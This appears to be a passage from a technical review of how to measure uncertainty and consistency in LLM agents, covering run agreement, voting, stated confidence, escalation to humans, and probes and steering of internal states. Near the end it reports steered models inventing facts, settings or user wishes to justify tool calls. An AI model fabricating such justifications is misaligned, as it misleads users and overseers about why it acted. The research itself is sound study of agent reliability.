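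Run length may explain part of that lead. Failed ALFWorld tasks averaged 46 to 48 steps, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones averaged 15 to 23. An agent that wanders back and forth repeats states and reaches places it doesn't visit in any other run, and both lower its GraphACM score. A score based on run length alone might also have done well, but the comparison didn't include one.

The weaker results on WebShop probably have a different cause. In nearly every run there, the agent searches, clicks on a product, selects options and buys, so runs can agree closely and still end with the wrong product. Some tasks that the agent never solved had high agreement. The rank correlation between agreement and success rate was 0.25 to 0.40 on WebShop, compared with 0.80 to 0.83 on ALFWorld.

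Ma and colleagues calculated the agreement score and the success label from the same ten runs. Their test therefore shows that agreement is associated with success within a batch of runs, which is a little easier than predicting whether new runs will succeed.

### Uncertainty over a whole run

Oh and colleagues give a general formula for the uncertainty of a run. Let Aᵢ be the agent's action at turn i and Oᵢ the observation that follows, such as a tool result or a customer's reply. Then

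U(run) = U(start) + Σ [U(Aᵢ | history) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, history)]

The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. If U is entropy, the formula is exact by the chain rule of probability. Many earlier methods are special cases of this formula. Methods for single questions keep one action term, while methods for chains of reasoning leave out the observations and take the sum, average or maximum of the action terms.

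In the earlier example, the support agent looks up the order first in 75 percent of runs and asks for a photo first in the other 25 percent. It gives a refund 85 percent of the time after the lookup and 40 percent of the time after asking for a photo. The first decision has an entropy of 0.81 bits, and the refund decision has an average entropy of 0.70 bits once the first decision is known. If nothing else varies, the whole run has an entropy of 1.51 bits.

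The observation terms are difficult to estimate. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's own model to estimate how unpredictable a simulated user's messages were, the estimates differed markedly from those of the model playing the user. They also argue that a good measure of uncertainty should fall when the agent resolves an ambiguity, for example by asking the customer a question. But a fall doesn't guarantee success. In their telephone-support tasks, the agent's average uncertainty fell more sharply late in failed runs than in successful ones. High uncertainty may mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that it has several good options.

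Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty in the present decision from the uncertainty it inherits from earlier ones. For the decision Yₜ at step t,

H(Yₜ) = H(Yₜ | earlier decisions) + I(Yₜ; earlier decisions)

The first term is the intrinsic uncertainty that remains when the earlier decisions are known. The second is the inherited uncertainty, or mutual information, which is how much knowing those decisions reduces uncertainty about this one. The support agent's overall refund rate of about 74 percent has an entropy of 0.83 bits, of which 0.70 are intrinsic and 0.13 are inherited. If the agent always gave a refund after a lookup and always escalated after asking for a photo, all of the uncertainty in the refund decision, 0.81 bits, would be inherited.

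Calculating the inherited part exactly would require exploring every path the agent could have taken. UProp instead samples ten runs per task. At each step of a run, it draws ten candidate decisions and picks one at random to continue with. It estimates intrinsic uncertainty from the candidates' token probabilities, and inherited uncertainty from how much the candidates at earlier steps differed in wording from the ones it picked.

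With that shortcut, the probabilities of the later decision cancel out of the estimate, so it measures how much the earlier decisions varied, not whether they affected the later one. If the agent words its policy searches in many ways but always finds the same rule, the refund decision inherits no uncertainty from the searches, but UProp's estimate could still be large.

Duan and colleagues also treat the sum of H(Yₜ) over all steps as the entropy of the whole run, which is correct only if the decisions are independent. For the support agent, that sum is 0.81 + 0.83 = 1.64 bits, while the chain rule gives 1.51. The sum is too high by the inherited 0.13 bits, which it includes twice. UProp is therefore better used to rank runs than to estimate their entropy.

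UProp was slightly better than simpler scores at ranking correct results above incorrect ones. Averaged over five models, its AUROC was 0.771 on operating-system tasks and 0.628 on multi-step questions. The best alternative, which averaged ordinary entropy over the steps, reached 0.748 and 0.593. On the operating-system tasks, removing inherited uncertainty lowered UProp's AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. Inherited uncertainty also made up most of the total at later steps, partly because the formula adds a term for every earlier decision.

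Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, object that UProp can score a run only after it ends. Their own measure is the expected disagreement between two future runs from the same state:

E[Σ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ)]

Here d is 0 if the two actions at step t mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. They train a small network on pairs of completed runs to predict this sum from the current state, so scoring a new state requires no further runs. Like the simpler step-by-step measures, this measure pairs actions by step number, so doing the same two things in a different order can raise the score. It also includes all the disagreement that follows from an early split, which GraphACM tries to remove by comparing only actions taken in the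 same situation.

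## Whether agreement predicts success

Agents succeed more often on tasks that they handle the same way in every run. Much of this association comes from easy tasks, which agents both handle consistently and solve. An agent can also make the same mistake in every run, so using low agreement as a warning can miss some failures.

### Consistent and inconsistent questions

Mehta gave 200 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs, to agents built on four models. The agents had to find those paragraphs among ten by searching for titles and opening the text. Each agent attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta called a question consistent if the ten runs contained at most two distinct action sequences, and inconsistent if they contained at least four.

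| Model | Accuracy on consistent questions | Accuracy on inconsistent questions | AUROC for detecting failure | Correlation after controlling for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The AUROC column shows how well disagreement identified questions with a wrong majority answer. Mehta reports the best measure for each model, which was the number of distinct sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the final answers for the others. Mehta picked the best measures using these same questions, so the values would probably be slightly lower on new ones. Early agreement was much less informative. Agreement on the second step's action predicted a correct majority answer with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60.

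Difficulty could explain these results, because a hard question can make an agent both behave inconsistently and fail. Mehta measured each question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models, then calculated the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy while controlling for difficulty. More varied behaviour was still fairly strongly associated with lower accuracy for Gemini, but the association was weak for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude. On the 132 easiest questions, Claude was right more than 90 percent of the time whether or not it behaved consistently, so agreement could predict little about its success.

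This control may be too strict. Each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so controlling for difficulty also removes part of the outcome that agreement is meant to predict. Averaging only the other three models' accuracies would avoid this.

A warning that only identifies hard questions can help a company decide which answers to check, but it can't show which of two attempts at the same question is better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* distinguishes these two abilities in an agent trained to predict its own success. From the first step, the agent recognised which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. An agreement score for a whole task can't make that second distinction, since every attempt gets the same score.

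### Voting and filtering

A researcher with three runs of the same task can take the majority answer, or accept an answer only if all three runs give it. Mehta compared the two:

| Model | One run | Majority of three | All three agree | Share of questions answered when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
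| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting raised accuracy by 0 to 2 percentage points, while filtering raised it by 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini, though only on the questions the filter left in. Even with ten runs, voting added only 4.4 points for Llama and 2 or less for the others.

For example, suppose the support agent handles 100 disputes. It gets 60 right in every run and gives each of another 10 the same wrong answer in every run. On each of the other 30, it is equally likely to give the right answer or the only possible wrong one. A single run gets 75 disputes right on average. A majority of three also averages 75, because voting can't improve on an even split. All three runs agree on an average of 77.5 disputes, made up of the 70 where the agent never varies and a quarter of the other 30. They are right on 63.75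 of these, or 82 percent.

Voting can also make an agent less accurate. Mouzouni shows that voting favours the right answer only if that answer is more likely than each wrong one. If an agent gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over three runs is right only 35 percent of the time. How a researcher groups answers can also change which one wins. Suppose the agent writes the right answer in two ways, each 25 percent of the time, and one wrong answer 40 percent of the time. The wrong answer wins unless the researcher counts the two versions together.

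Wang and colleagues gained far more from voting, nearly 18 points on school mathematics. Mehta attributes the difference to systematic errors by agents. An agent that searches for the wrong person early on may not correct the mistake, and other runs may make the same search. This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues used different tasks and older models, which could also account for much of the difference.

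### When every run is wrong

In the example of 100 disputes, requiring more runs to agree would raise accuracy towards 60 out of 70, or 86 percent, but no higher, because the ten consistent mistakes would always pass the filter. In Mehta's experiments, consistent questions with a wrong majority answer made up 10 percent of the total for Claude, 9 percent for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 5.5 percent for Llama. These questions accounted for 61 percent of Claude's errors but only 25 percent of Llama's, which partly explains why voting helped Llama most.

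About 30 percent of the consistent errors on hard questions were marked wrong only because their wording differed from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". This figure is approximate because one person made the judgements. Still, the true ceiling is probably somewhat higher than the one calculated from Mehta's scoring.

Gemini probably gained little because its runs often reached the same wrong answer by different paths, and the filter compares answers, not paths. Three Gemini runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17 percent of questions, nearly twice Gemini's 9 percent rate of consistent errors under Mehta's categories, which count paths. Mehta attributes the small gain to a high rate of consistent errors relative to inconsistent successes, but that ratio was higher for Claude and GPT-5, which both gained much more. Filtering by path might have worked better.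 Gemini took at most two paths on 61 percent of questions and was right 86.5 percent of the time on those, although it took ten runs to identify them.

Agreement can be equally high for a very good agent and a very bad one. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) examines how agents choose a way to recover from a failure. Suppose a researcher tries three recovery actions once each, keeps the best, including any ties, and then repeats the test. If each action succeeds 90 percent of the time, the two tests select the same set of actions 55.3 percent of the time. The result is the same if each action succeeds 10 percent of the time, because all three usually fail and therefore tie. In the paper's experiments with the small Qwen3-8B model, this kind of agreement was 84.0 percent, but the selected actions succeeded only 37.9 percent of the time.

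Consistent failures also need different remedies from inconsistent ones. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a scientific simulator, recommends reporting the two separately. Some questions that an agent always gets wrong are beyond the model's abilities. The agent gets other questions right in some runs and wrong in others because it navigates long simulator output differently, so a better interface might help.

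### Agents that call tools

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. The agents succeeded 90.2 percent of the time when the edit similarity between runs' tool sequences was at least 0.90, and 61.2 percent of the time when it was lower.

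Part of this gap may come from the scoring. A run counted as successful only if it used certain required tools, so an agent that sometimes skipped one would have both lower similarity and more failures. Yagubyan also didn't control for difficulty.

Yagubyan found no significant correlation between success and agreement on the tools' arguments, and concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the measured correlation was 0.12 across at most 114 combinations of model and task, so the true value could be about 0.3, close to the 0.32 measured for tool sequences. In tests by Ma and colleagues, argument agreement predicted success better than tool-sequence similarity did, with an average AUROC of 0.729 compared with 0.674.

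Yagubyan also recommends monitoring only an agent's first two tool calls, because 60 percent of differences between runs began there. But the steps where runs often diverge aren't necessarily good places to detect failure, as Mehta's weak results for the second step show.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested a wider range of signals with five models and four sets of tasks. Three sets simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and the fourth involved more general tool use. For each task, they recorded a reference run at temperature 0 and three more at 0.7, then tried to predict whether the reference run had succeeded.

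| Signal | Extra computation per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.63 |
| Agent's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between actions | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between outcomes, by a judge | Three runs and three model calls | 0.69 |
| Agreement between closing messages | Three runs and a small language model | 0.60 |

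These averages use the best score of each type for each combination of model and task set. This favours types with more scores to choose from, and there were four for actions but only two for self-assessment. The difference between 0.71 and 0.69 is therefore not good evidence that agreement works better.

The best predictor of success differed across models and tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.43 for the better self-assessment. For gpt-4o-mini on telephone support, judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34, worse than guessing, compared with 0.85 for self-assessment. That agent succeeded on only 11 percent of the tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with failures. Each case had only 12 or 13 examples of the rarer outcome, so the exact values are uncertain. Of the five airline comparisons between the best agreement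 score and the best self-assessment, only Qwen3.5-9B's showed a clear difference.

Across the three customer-service sets, the judge found matching outcomes in 95 percent of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22 percent of pairs where only one succeeded, and 40 percent of pairs where both failed. Agreement therefore suggests success if the agent usually succeeds, but if it usually fails, most matching pairs may be repeated failures.

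On the airline tasks, a low number of turns predicted success better than the best agreement score did for three of the five models, and counting turns requires no extra runs.

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested whether the agent's decisiveness at individual steps predicted success. They resampled the next action five times at each of 647 decision points in gpt-4o-mini's 50 airline runs. The new action had the same name as the recorded one about 92 percent of the time, and a run's average match rate predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.59. This is weak evidence because only 12 runs succeeded, but it suggests that an agent can be decisive at nearly every step and still fail.

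### Why results for stated confidence differ

Asking an agent how confident it is takes much less computation than running it three more times. The studies seem to disagree about whether it works:

| Study | Tasks | What the agent states | What the score predicts | AUROC of stated confidence or self-assessment | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta | Questions | A rating from 0 to 100 | Whether the majority answer is right | 0.48 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
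| Ma and colleagues | Household, apps, shopping | Yes or no, with a probability | Whether at least half of ten runs succeed | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Customer service, tool use | Yes or no with a probability, or true or false | Whether one reference run succeeds | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In a household simulation, the transcript often shows whether the agent put the object in the right place or ran out of steps, whereas a wrong answer to a factual question can look as convincing as a right one. Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Stated confidence predicted success much better in the household simulation than in the simulated shop, where buying the wrong product can look like a success.

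Results for other question-answering agents are also modest. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.66, 0.59 and 0.61 for stated confidence on three sets of questions. The agents were overconfident on the two harder sets, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 45 and 66 percentage points.

The prompts differed too. Bouchard and Chauhan gave the model the company's policy and told it to count partial completion, wrong arguments and skipped confirmations as failures. Mehta asked for a single self-rating after each run. Clear criteria may make self-assessment easier, but none of these studies varied the prompt while keeping the tasks the same.

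The AUROC also depends on whether a study predicts the outcome of one run or of several. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on half of its tasks and 20 percent of the time on the rest, and a score perfectly separates the two groups. The score's AUROC for predicting whether at least half of ten runs succeed is about 0.98. For a single run, it's only 0.80, because the agent sometimes fails at the easier tasks and succeeds at the harder ones. This could explain why both signals had higher AUROCs in Ma and colleagues' tests than in Bouchard and Chauhan's.

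Training can also improve stated confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a small model's stated confidence at every step had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.58 before training and 0.68 to 0.85 after training on the outcomes of whole attempts. Some of that improvement reflects how far the agent was into the run, since a predictor that used only the step number and output length did at least as well in two of the three environments.

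When an agent's stated confidence predicts success about as well as chance, combining it with agreement between runs is unlikely to help, and it didn't in Mehta's tests. Where the transcript contains good evidence of success, it makes sense to try self-assessment first and use repeated runs only if they improve predictions on the same tasks.

### When to act, abstain or ask a person

The right response to disagreement depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the agent's proposed action is right, L the cost of a wrong action, and C the cost of asking a person who always decides correctly. Acting costs less on average when (1 − p) × L is less than C, or

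p > 1 − C/L

If a wrong refund costs $40 and human review costs $5, the agent should act only when p is above 0.875. If no reviewer is available, the agent can abstain and leave the dispute open. If leaving it open costs $8, the threshold falls to 0.80.

The value of p should come from the agent's success rate on past cases with the same level of agreement. The level of agreement itself is a poor substitute because, in Mehta's data, it differed from accuracy by an average of 9 to 17 percentage points.

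Suppose the support agent had the same results as GPT-5 on Mehta's questions. It would be right 79.6 percent of the time in a single run. Three runs would agree on 55.2 percent of disputes, and the agreed action would be right 88.1 percent of the time. For a $40 mistake, acting on unanimous cases and asking about the rest would cost

0.552 × 0.119 × $40 + 0.448 × $5 = $4.87 per dispute

The next table compares this policy with always acting and always asking.

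| Cost of a mistake | Always act on one run | Act if three runs agree, otherwise ask | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.04 | $2.90 | $5.00 |
| $20 | $4.08 | $3.55 | $5.00 |
| $40 | $8.16 | $4.87 | $5.00 |
| $100 | $20.40 | $8.81 | $5.00 |

Filtering is the cheapest policy only when a mistake costs between about $16 and $42. If a mistake costs less, the cheapest policy is to let the agent act even when its runs disagree. If it costs more, the cheapest policy is to have a person decide every case. The table leaves out the cost of the runs. Mehta estimates that three runs cost 3 to 15 cents per question, which could cancel the 13-cent saving in the $40 row.

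The upper limit is also uncertain. The 88.1 percent accuracy comes from about 110 questions, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 81 to 93 percent. The cost of a mistake at which asking becomes cheaper could therefore be from about $26 to $70. When mistakes are expensive, it is safer to compare the threshold with the lower end of the accuracy interval.

To apply the rule, a company would:

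1. choose the number of runs, the sampling settings and what counts as agreement;
2. measure how often the agent is right at each level of agreement, using past cases with known outcomes;
3. calculate the threshold from the costs of a mistake, a review and a delay;
4. make the repeated runs with simulated tools, and carry out the agreed action once if it passes the threshold.

The company should repeat the measurements whenever it changes the model, the tasks or the temperature. When Mehta lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0 on 20 questions, Gemini's average number of distinct sequences fell from 2.2 to 1.0, but its accuracy stayed at 75 percent. At the lower temperature, more cases would pass the same filter even though the agent would be no better at the task. Mehta also warns that filtering may exclude some groups more than others, such as people who write in minority languages, so the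 company should check whose cases are sent to a person.

Bouchard and Chauhan scored only completed runs, so their results don't show whether stopping an agent partway would prevent harm. They advise against using any of these signals as a safety check without testing it on the model and tasks in question.

Catching consistent mistakes requires a check that doesn't depend on the agent. *IRIS* (Manna, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates the properties of materials. When a check fails, the system tries a stored rule, then asks a language model to choose from a list of fixes, and finally asks a person. In tests on 53 recorded failures, almost all of the models' harmful choices came in 11 cases where the right response was to stop. Two models that the researchers examined closely made harmful choices in an average of 3.2 and 1.0 of those cases. The researchers then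 had ordinary code remove any fix that didn't apply to the error and stop the system if none was left. After this change, neither model made a harmful choice in those cases.

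## Reading confidence from internal model states

Repeated runs show only what an agent does. A researcher with access to the model itself can also look for signs of decisiveness inside it:

- Token probabilities or logit differences show how strongly the model favours each option at the moment of choice.
- Probes predict the choice from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process each token.
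- Steering changes those activations, to test whether the pattern a probe detected affects the choice.

Token probabilities and probes need only one run per decision, so they use far less computation than resampling. But their confidence estimates can differ from those obtained by resampling, especially when the agent reasons before it acts.

### Token probabilities at the moment of choice

If an agent chooses without reasoning first, its token probabilities for the answer are its choice probabilities, so reading them once can replace hundreds of runs. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a model trained to forecast news events in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. When they made it answer immediately, its token probabilities closely matched how often it gave each answer across repeated samples, with a correlation of 0.98.

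A clean reading takes some care. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, had Google's Gemma-2-9B model play a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. Some prompts said that picking 3 would cause pain, and others that picking 2 would bring pleasure. To measure how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3, they took these steps:

1. They gave the model the prompt and read its logits for the first token of the answer.
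2. They combined the logits of all tokens that mean "2", such as the digit with and without a space before it, and did the same for "3".
3. They subtracted the second total from the first to get the logit difference.
4. They applied the logistic function to get the probability of 2, given that the model picks either 2 or 3.

The combined logit in step 2 is ln Σ eᶻ, where z is the logit of each variant. Suppose two variants of "2" each have a logit of 1, and the only variant of "3" has a logit of 1.5. The token with the highest logit is a "3", but the combined logit for "2" is 1.69, so the model is more likely to pick "2". In the experiment, the average logit difference was 1.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.78 for "2".

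The logit difference also includes any bias the model has toward a particular answer label. In some tests, Kumaran and colleagues therefore asked each question twice, swapping the labels the second time, and averaged the results.

### Do logit differences behave like evidence?

A large logit difference shows that the model strongly favours an option, but the model may have no good reason to. Kumaran and colleagues investigated this using statistical decision confidence, a theory from neuroscience. Imagine an observer who must judge which of two circles is larger. The observer doesn't know the true difference, Δ, and has only a noisy impression of it:

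d = Δ + ε

where ε is random error. The sign of d determines the choice. Its size determines how likely the choice is to be right, because noise alone seldom produces a large d. If a language model's logit difference works like d, it should have four signatures:

1. The model chooses an option more often as the evidence for it grows.
2. The logit difference rises steadily with the evidence.
3. Among equally difficult questions, the model is right more often when the logit difference is larger.
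4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the logit difference rises on correct trials and falls on errors.

The fourth is the least obvious. When the evidence is strong, the observer makes an error only if noise pushes the impression past zero, and the impression then usually ends up only slightly past it. The table gives the average size of d when the noise has a standard normal distribution.

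| True evidence | Chance of a correct choice | Average size of d when correct | Average size of d when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Kumaran and colleagues call this pattern the folded-X. A heuristic score that merely rises with the evidence could produce the first two signatures, so the last two are the stricter tests.

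Identical images give identical logits, so the researchers made many images with equal evidence but different incidental details, such as the circles' exact positions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, had all four signatures when it compared contrast, size and shape. On the contrast task, difficulty alone predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.907 for the logit difference alone and 0.926 for the two together. On the size task, the logit difference grew by 7.2 per unit of evidence on correct trials and shrank by 3.7 on errors.

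The folded-X pattern also appeared when Qwen judged which of two cities had more people, although it was right only 62 percent of the time. Three other models, including one that reasons before answering, gave similar results on visual tasks. The exception was Gemma 3, whose logit difference on errors stayed flat instead of falling on the contrast task.

The pattern disappeared in more complex visual reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues asked two models about computer-generated scenes, for example whether two groups contained the same number of objects, and blurred the images to make the questions harder. The logit difference still helped predict which answers were correct, raising the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 over blur alone. But when the models answered incorrectly, the logit difference stayed flat or rose as the images became clearer.

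They argue that this result neither confirms nor refutes their account, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the theory makes no clear prediction about it. This is reasonable, but the good evidence still comes only from tasks much simpler than an agent's. Nobody can say how many units of evidence a customer's complaint provides for a refund, so researchers can't yet run the same test on the refund agent.

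The signatures show that larger differences go with more reliable choices, but a researcher has to compare the differences with known answers to learn how reliable any particular choice is.

The model can also use this signal poorly. In a follow-up, the researchers told Qwen to withhold its contrast answer unless it estimated at least a 60 percent chance that the answer was right. Qwen withheld 88 percent of its answers, even though 91 percent of the withheld answers were right. The answers it gave were mostly those with the largest logit differences, and 99.95 percent were right.

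### Certain in every run, split overall

Suppose the refund agent reasons before it acts. In half of the runs, it concludes that the customer is eligible and then chooses the refund with probability 0.99. In the other half, it concludes that the customer isn't eligible and then chooses escalation with probability 0.99. The final token looks almost certain in every run, but the refund's choice share is 50 percent.

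To see why, let r be one piece of reasoning that the model could write from this prefix. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), which describes a method for guiding a model's reasoning, gives the probability of a run as the probability of each reasoning step in turn, multiplied together, times the probability of the answer after those steps. Adding up every run that ends in A gives

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r)

P(A) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50

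The final-token reading is P(A | r) for the reasoning r that the model wrote in that run. The choice share estimates the whole sum over the reasoning it could have written. The next table compares this agent with two others.

| Agent | P(A) after half of the reasoning paths | P(A) after the other half | Final-token probability of the favoured option | Choice share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split by its reasoning | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
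| Undecided to the end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decisive | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A researcher can tell the split, decisive and undecided agents apart by using both a final-token reading and the choice share. Neither is enough alone, because the split agent looks like the decisive one in a single final-token reading and like the undecided one in its choice share. The split agent's choice has an entropy of 1 bit, but only 0.08 bits remain once the reasoning is known. The other 0.92 bits come from differences in the reasoning the model writes from run to run.

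Averaging the final-token probability of A over many runs recovers the choice share, but it saves almost no computation for the split agent. Nearly all of that agent's variation is between runs, so 20 readings are about as informative as 21 counted choices. For the undecided agent, one reading would be enough.

The average has to be over probabilities because averaging logit differences can give the wrong answer. Suppose 70 percent of the reasoning paths favour A and 30 percent favour B, again with probability 0.99. The logit difference is 4.6 in the first group and −4.6 in the second, so the average is 1.84. The logistic function converts this to 0.86, but the true share of choices for A is 0.70.

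The example is a calculation, and real agents may be less extreme. Some indirect evidence suggests that reasoning models settle much of their uncertainty before they answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that scores based on token probabilities were 3 to 20 percent higher in models' final answers than in their reasoning. This is weak evidence about choices, since an answer also contains easily predicted words.

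*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares token probabilities with stated confidence. In four models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran attributes the change to uncertainty being spread over the reasoning instead of concentrated in the answer token.

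The logit difference saturates once a reasoning model has stated its answer, so Kumaran and colleagues cut off their model's reasoning at 90 percent of its length and made it answer from there. This gives a more graded measure of confidence, but if the reasoning has already settled on A or B by then, the measure still describes only that one reasoning path.

### Decoding a choice before the reasoning starts

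A probe can look for a decision much earlier. To build one, a researcher records the activations at a chosen layer and token for many prompts, notes what the model went on to do each time, and fits a simple classifier:

p̂ = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, and σ is the logistic function. The researcher then tests the probe on examples that weren't used to train it.

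Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. They gave requests from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks to two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Only some of the requests came with a suitable tool. The probes read the activations just before the model wrote its first word of reasoning.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It fell noticeably about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decision the probe detected before the reasoning matched the one it detected at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

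The results show that a model's eventual choice can often be predicted from its internal state before it reasons. The title suggests that the models decide first and think afterwards, but the results don't show that a model is committed before it reasons, in the sense that it would make the same choice if run again.

One reason is that the AUROC compares different prompts. Before any reasoning, the activations depend only on the prompt, so the probe gives the same score in every run of the same prompt, apart from numerical noise. If the refund agent splits evenly across runs on one dispute, a probe at this point can at best output 0.5 and can't predict which way a given run will go.

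A high AUROC is compatible with many such splits. Suppose an agent always calls a tool on 40 percent of prompts, never calls it on another 40 percent, and is equally likely to call it or not on each of the remaining 20 percent. A probe that outputs the exact probability of a call for each prompt would have an AUROC of 0.98, even though the agent is undecided on a fifth of the prompts.

The probe may also be detecting a feature of the prompt that correlates with the decision, rather than the decision itself. A model usually won't call a tool when the available ones obviously don't fit the request, so a probe could do well by detecting only that mismatch. Bianco and Shiller checked for a similar problem by comparing their probe with a classifier that only counted words. The probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly (an AUROC of 1), even from the model's first layers, while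 the classifier reached 0.74. But the probe had the advantage of being scored on the same prompts used to fit it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much it detected beyond vocabulary.

### Can later reasoning change the answer?

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested early decoding more directly. They gave five small models four kinds of two-option question and trained probes to decode the answer from activations just before the reasoning. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 on anachronism questions, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy the most. This would be expected if the models worked out the logic answers while reasoning.

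Cox and colleagues then took 50 correct answers for each model and task, and replaced the reasoning with a row of dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20 percent of the answers changed, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning. But when they inserted reasoning with a mistake in it, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The probes had predicted these answers almost perfectly, so an answer that can be decoded early can still be easy to overturn.

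Models might rarely write such misleading reasoning themselves, in which case their early answers would usually stay the same after reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made their forecasting model answer each question immediately, then let it reason ten times. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67 percent of the main test questions, and on 56 and 64 percent of questions from two other sets. Reasoning mostly made the model favour its leading candidate more strongly, and it raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test.

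*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) measured how early five models settle on an answer by asking them for a trial answer after each reasoning step. Between 41 and 52 percent of the reasoning came after the trial answer first matched the final one. This may overstate how early the models committed, because a trial answer can match the final one and then change. For example, a model guessing between two options at every step would match its final answer on the first step half the time.

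### Steering

Steering tests whether the direction that a probe finds actually affects the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before tool calls, μ₊, and the activations before responses without one, μ₋. The difference between these averages is the steering vector:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations (h′ = h + αv). A positive α should encourage tool calls, and a negative α should discourage them. The table shows how many of 100 choices flipped at the strongest setting.

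| Model | Benchmark | From tool call to no call | From no call to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no choices flipped. General disruption or ordinary variation between runs is therefore unlikely to have caused the flips in the table.

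The models often made up reasons for their new choices. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it produced a justification for setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning, and for Qwen on When2Call they agreed on the category for 58 of the 62 added tool calls. In 53 of these, the steered model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

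This is strong evidence that the direction influences the choice, but weaker evidence that the choice was fixed before the reasoning. The researchers derived the direction from activations before the reasoning but added it throughout the run, so it could have changed the reasoning as the model wrote it or pushed the final choice directly. With reasoning off, at most 29 of 100 of Qwen's choices flipped. More flipped with reasoning on, so part of the effect may have passed through the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also steered throughout the response and note the same ambiguity in their results. A cleaner test would steer only before the reasoning, or stop steering just before the answer.

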